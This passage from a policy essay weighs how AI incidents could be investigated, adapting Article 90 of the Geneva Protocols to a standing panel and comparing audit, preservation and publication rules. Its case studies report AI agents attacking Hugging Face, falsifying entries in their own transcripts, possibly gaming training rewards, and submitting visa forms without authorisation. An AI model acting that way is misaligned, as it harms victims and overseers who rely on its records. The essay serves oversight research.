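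New York's attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to report or that make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can already issue subpoenas when investigating fraud or persistent illegality by a business, and could use these powers to obtain the internal records behind a disputed claim about safety testing. But the attorney general investigates to decide whether to bring a case, and may never publish an account of an incident that does not lead to one. The new office could provide some of these accounts in its annual reports if it chooses to discuss individual disputes.

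### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic says its own pledge is to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, and it presented the METR agreement partly as a way of keeping that pledge.

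The accord is voluntary, so an auditor can see only what the company agrees to show. It also seems to leave companies a lot of freedom in how they arrange access. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite it in support of their programmes, but METR can read internal systems at Anthropic much as an employee would, while Apollo needs OpenAI's approval for its interviews. An auditor that found a broken commitment would have to rely on its own contract for the right to report it.

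In October, the White House demanded that developers notify victims and disclose incidents immediately. Its Super Intelligence Force can question a developer at any time, without waiting for a complaint, but no known law lets it subpoena the answers.

A developer would still find it hard to ignore the White House, which influences federal contracts, export rules and other policies that matter to AI companies. That pressure may get answers faster than a court could, but it depends on the president's priorities, and the administration could drop an inquiry that became inconvenient. In October the Force relied on Anthropic's own account, so it has not yet shown that it can check what a developer tells it.

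### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, alongside a wider dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, officials could use the channel to ask what had happened and whether it was deliberate, and a quick answer could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

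The arrangement gives neither government a right to inspect the other's developers. An American official could ask about a Chinese model, but would have to accept the reply or look for other evidence. The arrangement is therefore closer to the diplomatic contacts that come before a treaty inquiry than to the inquiry itself. Such contacts can still be useful, particularly since neither country currently accepts the Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission's authority in advance.

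The table sets out what each arrangement allows in a disputed breach.

| Arrangement | Can it open an inquiry on its own initiative? | Can it compel evidence? | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, while its access lasts | No | Anthropic says METR will publish its risk assessments, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only within the agreed subjects | No | Public reports planned, with limits set by agreement |
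| UK AI Security Institute | Only with the developer's cooperation | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes, over a possible breach of the AI Act or a systemic risk | Yes, including access to the model | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, over a possible breach of state law | Yes, through the attorney general | Annual reports, but not on each inquiry |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depends on the company's agreement | No | No known duty |
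| Super Intelligence Force | It can question a developer at any time | No known power | No known duty |
| US-China incident channel | Either government can raise an incident | No | No known duty |

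## Could a permanent body accepted by separate declaration investigate AI incidents?

Nobody appears to have proposed a standing panel of investigators for AI incidents, whose authority developers or states would accept by a separate declaration. Plans for international AI institutions instead include agencies that would set standards, keep registers of incidents, audit developers or settle disputes.

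Governments may soon face this question in practice. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Members of such a framework would eventually accuse each other of breaking it, and Article 90 offers a ready-made text for investigating those accusations that many governments have already accepted.

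### The nearest proposals

Several proposed bodies would collect reports of incidents without investigating them. The Global AI Observatory in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* would keep a registry of adverse incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. In UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the idea to independent air accident investigation. But air accident investigators examine the wreckage themselves, while a registry depends on what companies choose to report.

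Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for incident reporting, but they do not mention a power to investigate. Under their proposal, a coalition of willing states, companies and scientific institutions could start work without waiting for everyone else, which is also the main advantage of an optional declaration.

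Other proposals would give outsiders continuous oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. A post on Völkerrechtsblog proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with authority to monitor compliance. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Bodies like these might already hold much of the evidence when a dispute began. But they would require far more of governments than Article 90 does, so governments would probably take longer to agree to them.

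The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) is the proposal closest to a procedure for disputed breaches. It suggests an agency to monitor implementation and an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes, though adjudicators would still need someone to gather the facts.

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules do not require an outside investigation. GovAI addresses its recommendations to lawmakers in Europe and the American states, so the resulting inquiries would be compulsory and mostly national.

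Governments could also extend an existing organisation. LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* includes proposals to build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Under that organisation's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. This works partly because much of the evidence is at the crash site. When an AI agent breaks into a computer abroad, most of the evidence is in the developer's country, so under the same rule the victim's government would lead the investigation but have little evidence to examine.

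### What investigators would need

After the Hugging Face attack, METR said outside investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They should also have complete transcripts or test environments, and be able to interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. Those searches could show how often similar behaviour occurred during training. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggested removing parts of the training data and studying how the model's behaviour changes.

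At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had access to only the transcripts and interviews from this list. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records such an inquiry would use. Developers should log the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software that connects it to its tools. These logs would include the instructions, any web pages the agent read, its recorded reasoning and its actions. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and settings. A change log would help them check whether a recent update caused the problem. For each tool, developers should record how the agent gained access and what state the tool was in before, during and after use. If an agent fills in a visa form, for instance,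 the record should show what the form contained at each stage.

Investigators would need different records to test different explanations of the Hugging Face attack. One possible cause is that many agents had impossible tasks, which investigators could check from the task files. Another is that training had rewarded cheating, which they would need training records to check. The agents may also have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Their recorded reasoning might show this, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Investigators who have only transcripts are likely to favour the explanations that transcripts can reveal.

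These lists mostly concern the agent. An inquiry into a broken commitment would also need the company's test schedules, approvals and internal messages. When several companies or countries are involved, investigators would need to establish who was responsible for each part of the system. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends shared investigation procedures that link an event to the organisations responsible for the model, the hardware, their integration and any later modifications.

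Article 90 guarantees none of this, because its chamber has no compulsory powers. In an AI version, the declaration would therefore have to list exactly what access the developer accepts. If a developer accepted only the panel's general authority, investigators would still have to negotiate for each transcript.

### Why early preservation matters

Investigators need developers to preserve records early because companies routinely delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic by default stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

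Those periods applied to customers' data, and a developer may keep its own test records much longer. But if OpenAI had deleted its test records after 30 days, the records from 11 July, the first day of the attack on Hugging Face, would have disappeared on 10 August. That was five days before the investigators began their last visit, when they received most of their 1,300 transcripts. In August, Anthropic could find an incident from January because it still had the transcripts.

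AI agents may also alter the evidence, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI. A developer that discovers this has good reason to shut the model down quickly, but investigators may need a secure copy of the model to find out what caused the behaviour.

### Three disputes under three kinds of inquiry

Suppose ten AI developers sign a safety accord with a close copy of Article 90. Each developer may declare that it accepts inquiries by a standing panel. Only a developer that has made this declaration may request an inquiry into another, and the panel publishes its report only if both sides ask it to. In disputes between governments, the same rules would apply to states.

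The table compares this copy with an ad hoc inquiry and with a national board that has powers like the NTSB's, using three disputes. Two are real: the Hugging Face attack, and the 20 incomplete visa applications that Claude agents submitted through the US State Department's website. In the third, which is invented, state A accuses state B of exceeding a treaty limit on the computing power used to train a model.

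| Dispute and type of inquiry | Who can open it | Whose consent may be missing | When investigators secure evidence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: Article 90 copy | Another developer that has declared | OpenAI's | After someone identifies OpenAI's agents and makes a request | Nothing, unless both sides ask |
| Hugging Face: ad hoc | OpenAI, by inviting investigators | None, but OpenAI sets the terms | From 29 July | A redacted report on 26 August |
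| Hugging Face: compulsory board | The board | None | As soon as the board learns of the attack | A full report, perhaps years later |
| Visa forms: Article 90 copy | Another developer that has declared | Anthropic's | After Anthropic's disclosure and a request | Nothing, unless both sides ask |
| Visa forms: ad hoc | Anthropic, or METR using its existing access | Anthropic's, if it ends that access | When METR takes up the case | METR's findings, subject to redactions |
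| Visa forms: compulsory board | The board, if the case is serious enough | None | After Anthropic reports the incident | Probably a short report |
| Training limit: Article 90 copy | A or another state that has declared | B's | When B admits the investigators | Nothing, unless A and B both ask |
| Training limit: ad hoc | A and B together | B's | After they agree terms | Whatever they agree |
| Training limit: compulsory board | B's own national board | None within B | When B's board acts | Whatever B's law requires |

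Under the copy of Article 90, Hugging Face could not have requested an inquiry into the attack on it, much as MSF could not after the Kunduz attack. Another developer would have had to make the request. Anthropic would have been an awkward accuser, since it disclosed break-ins by its own models that same month.

Article 90 would also let a competitor obtain confidential evidence by requesting an inquiry, a problem it was never meant to handle. The chamber must disclose all its evidence to both sides, so Google could have requested an inquiry and received transcripts from an unreleased OpenAI model. Any developer would probably refuse to make a declaration on those terms. An AI version would have to let the accused see the evidence against it but give the accuser only the findings.

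A permanent panel would not have saved much time either. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Under Article 90, an accuser has to name the party it accuses. If nobody could have done so before 20 July, when OpenAI copied the agents' message board, a permanent panel would have saved at most nine days over the ad hoc inquiry.

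A board that can investigate an event before anyone knows who caused it could have started with evidence from the victim, Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The board could have used that record to search for the source and ordered likely developers to preserve their logs. More reliable attribution of agents, another of GovAI's recommendations, would have made the search easier.

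OpenAI's consent might not have been enough for an international panel. CNA reports that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. A government could similarly stop a developer from opening its files to foreign investigators, even if the developer had accepted them by declaration. The panel would therefore need the home government's agreement as well.

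A seven-person chamber would be out of proportion to 20 incomplete visa applications. The incident matters mainly as possible evidence of a wider problem, such as agents filling in official forms without authorisation. A permanent body could be useful if it kept track of small incidents and opened an inquiry when they formed a pattern. The panel copied from Article 90 could not do this, because it would have to wait for a developer to make an accusation.

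The evidence is also split between Anthropic, which has the agents' transcripts, and the State Department, which should have records of what reached its website. To check whether Anthropic's account is complete, a voluntary panel would have to compare the two, so it would need the department's cooperation too. The US government can already question Anthropic directly and has little reason to share sensitive records with a panel that rival companies helped to create.

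**The training limit.** Suppose the treaty caps each model at 10²⁵ operations, and A believes that B used 1.2 × 10²⁵. B has a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice. The time needed for the alleged training is

$$t = \frac{1.2 \times 10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 35\ \text{days}$$

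A might learn from abroad that the data centre drew full power for 35 days. B could have trained one model beyond the limit or two separate models that were each below it. Investigators would need to count the chips and read the records of which jobs ran on them.

Suppose the panel finds that B spent 26 days on the main training of one model and then nine days refining it. The main training used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so B complied if only that stage counts. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should include later stages. The panel could establish how long each stage lasted, but A and B would need a court or a clearer treaty to decide whether B broke the limit.

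Article 90 suits this dispute better than the other two. Both parties are governments with secrets to protect, and a confidential answer might be enough to keep A from exceeding the limit too. Article 90 still works only if both governments have made the declaration and B lets the investigators in. A compulsory national board would not help much, because A is unlikely to trust B's own agency to decide whether B cheated.

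### Declarations that bind towards everyone

The first change would be to drop reciprocity, so that a developer that declares accepts inquiries at the request of any other signatory. If four of the ten developers have declared, reciprocity requires both the accuser and the accused to be among those four, which covers 4 × 3 = 12 of the 90 possible combinations of accuser and accused. Without reciprocity, any of the nine other developers can accuse each of the four, which covers 36 combinations. Coverage then equals *k*/*n*, the share of developers that have declared.

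| Developers that have declared, out of 10 | Coverage with reciprocity | Coverage without reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 40% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Dropping reciprocity triples coverage in this example, and two of the four could withdraw without coverage falling below its original level.

The cost is that a developer gains less by declaring. In the earlier calculation, a state weighed the right to demand inquiries (*V*) and its reputation (*R*) against the expected cost of being investigated (*pC*). If any signatory can demand an inquiry without declaring, *V* no longer counts in favour of a declaration, and the condition becomes

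$$R > pC$$

With the earlier invented figures, the cautious party would still declare, because the reputational benefit of 2 exceeds its expected loss of 1. The risky party would not, because its expected loss of 15 is far greater than the benefit. But more potential accusers could raise the probability of being investigated, and if it rose above 4%, the cautious party would stay out too.

In compensation, a risky party could no longer declare safely just because few of its likely accusers had declared. A declaration would therefore be better evidence that a developer expects an inquiry to go well.

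### Who may open an inquiry

Letting victims request inquiries would address the most obvious weakness in the Hugging Face case. People affected by a failure often notice what automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But because victims cannot request an inquiry into something they have not noticed, the body would also need the power to act on information from researchers, journalists and employees.

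Investigating AI incidents would bring the body more work and more false accusations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a repository that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. If the body investigated only the other 159, it would still have about three a week. The paper also warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could deliberately cause incidents. A competitor might also cause one to start an inquiry into a rival.

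The body would need a published threshold for opening an investigation and a quick preliminary review. It could borrow the Committee against Torture's test for opening an inquiry, which filters out rumours without requiring proof in advance. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses the similar question of which triggers and thresholds should lead to an international response.

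If the body could also choose its own cases, developers would worry that it might pursue the most famous company instead of the most serious incident. A separate screening panel could reduce that risk but would add another delay.

### Automatic preservation

Developers could start preserving records before anyone requests an inquiry. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation is needed. Developers could keep logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling users' money. A request to the body, or a credible report from a victim, could oblige the developer to stop deleting any related records, including internal messages and the model itself.

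A freeze that began only when the developer recognised an incident would be too weak, because OpenAI took at least a week to recognise one. The default period must be long enough for outsiders to discover a problem. Ninety days would probably have been enough for the Hugging Face attack, but not for Anthropic's January incident, which came to light about seven months later.

Longer storage costs money and increases the harm from a data breach. Customers with zero-retention agreements may include hospitals and law firms that have good reasons for them. Preserved logs could also become evidence in lawsuits, which gives developers an incentive to record less.

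To limit these drawbacks, the developer could keep the records but let the body check whether anyone has altered them. Each day the developer would compute a short digital fingerprint of its logs and send only that to the body. Any later change to the logs would produce a different fingerprint. The body would learn nothing about the logs' contents, and a thief who broke into its computers would gain little. But a fingerprint cannot show that the logs were complete or accurate when it was computed. It would not have exposed the false entries that agents had already written into their transcripts at OpenAI.

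### Publication by default

Article 90 lets either side keep a report secret. A better rule for AI would require the body to publish its report after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and let it withhold a passage only for a specific reason. The developer could object to publishing a passage, but the body would decide. Accusers would then know in advance that a request would lead to a public report.

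Publication could discourage employees from speaking frankly, and the body would sometimes misjudge what was safe to release. Anthropic's objection to publishing evidence about its research speed would still apply in similar disputes, and some victims would not want to be named. The body would need to publish some findings in general terms and keep a confidential annex, so outsiders would still have to trust it on those points.

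GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection when they report candidly and early. This might partly offset the harm that publication does to developers. A private body cannot promise that prosecutors or regulators will hold back, so a government would have to create the protection. If the protection were too generous, a company could avoid penalties by confessing just before someone else discovered the problem.

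### Money and investigators

Under Article 90, the state that requests an inquiry pays for it in advance. The same rule would be a serious obstacle for a small company whose systems an AI agent had damaged, so a body that investigates AI incidents should have its own budget.

The NTSB has a budget of about $350,000 per employee ($140 million for roughly 400 staff). At that rate, a body with 20 staff would cost $7 million a year, or $700,000 for each of ten developers. AI specialists cost more, and an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face attack needs about $400,000 worth of AI use. But even $1.4 million a year each, twice the estimate, would be a small expense for the largest developers.

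It is harder to stop developers from using the money as leverage. Each developer could pay several years' fees in advance, with no refund if it withdrew. Governments or foundations could pay instead, but the body would be exposed to their budget cuts. The body should also buy AI services from several companies, so that it does not have to rely on the accused developer's models to read the evidence, as METR and Redwood largely did.

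The body could keep its permanent staff small by using a roster of outside experts, provided it checked them for conflicts of interest. Those checks would exclude many of the experts. Suppose the roster lists 40 people, and half of them have worked for the accused developer or a close competitor, own shares in one, or depend on access to one. If a quarter of the remaining 20 can start within a week, the body has five investigators, and possibly none of them knows the type of training at issue.

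A strict rule might also exclude METR, which needs developers' cooperation for much of its work. A looser rule could let experts with such ties collect and explain evidence, while people without them wrote the conclusions. This would resemble the NTSB's party system, and the body would need independent staff for the same reason.

### When acceptance stops being voluntary

Nearly all these changes make the body more useful by making a declaration riskier for the developer, so some developers would choose not to make one. The remaining option is to make acceptance a condition of something developers want.

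A government could require any developer that sells it AI services to accept the body. The developer could still refuse and lose the contract. This condition works best on companies that depend on public-sector customers, and only while the government wants to enforce it. An official who urgently needs a new model may be tempted to waive it.

Insurers could require developers to accept the body's investigations as a condition of covering damage by AI agents. They commonly require policyholders to cooperate with the insurer's own investigation of a claim, so requiring cooperation with an outside inquiry would extend that practice. But an insurer may prefer to keep damaging findings out of court, and the richest developers could do without insurance.

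A licence is much stronger. If the law prohibits a developer from training or releasing advanced models without a licence, and the licence requires the developer to accept inquiries, it can refuse only by leaving the business.

The earlier inequality shows the difference. Let *L* be what a developer loses by refusing. It declares if

$$R + L > pC$$

The risky developer has a reputational benefit of 2 and an expected cost of 15, so it joins once *L* exceeds 13. A modest contract might be worth 5, which is too little to change its decision, but a licence could be worth more than everything else in the calculation.

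Acceptance is voluntary if a developer can refuse and still run its business lawfully, even if it loses some customers, but not if refusing would force it to close. In some cases between these two, a developer is formally free to refuse but has little practical choice, for example if every major cloud provider required acceptance and the developer could not train a model without them.

The terms of withdrawal also matter, because a developer that can withdraw the day after an incident and avoid an inquiry has given little more than case-by-case consent. The declaration could require a year's notice and continue to cover anything that happened before the withdrawal took effect. This would bind a developer that no longer wanted to be bound, but only because it had agreed to the rule earlier, as with any long-term contract.

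Developers could agree in their declarations that an arbitrator may order them to hand over records and impose a financial penalty if they refuse. That power would be stronger than anything in Article 90, but it would still rest on consent, unlike a subpoena that also binds developers that never made a declaration. If a legislature is prepared to make the declaration a condition of a licence, it could give the body subpoena power directly, and developers could then challenge unreasonable demands in court.
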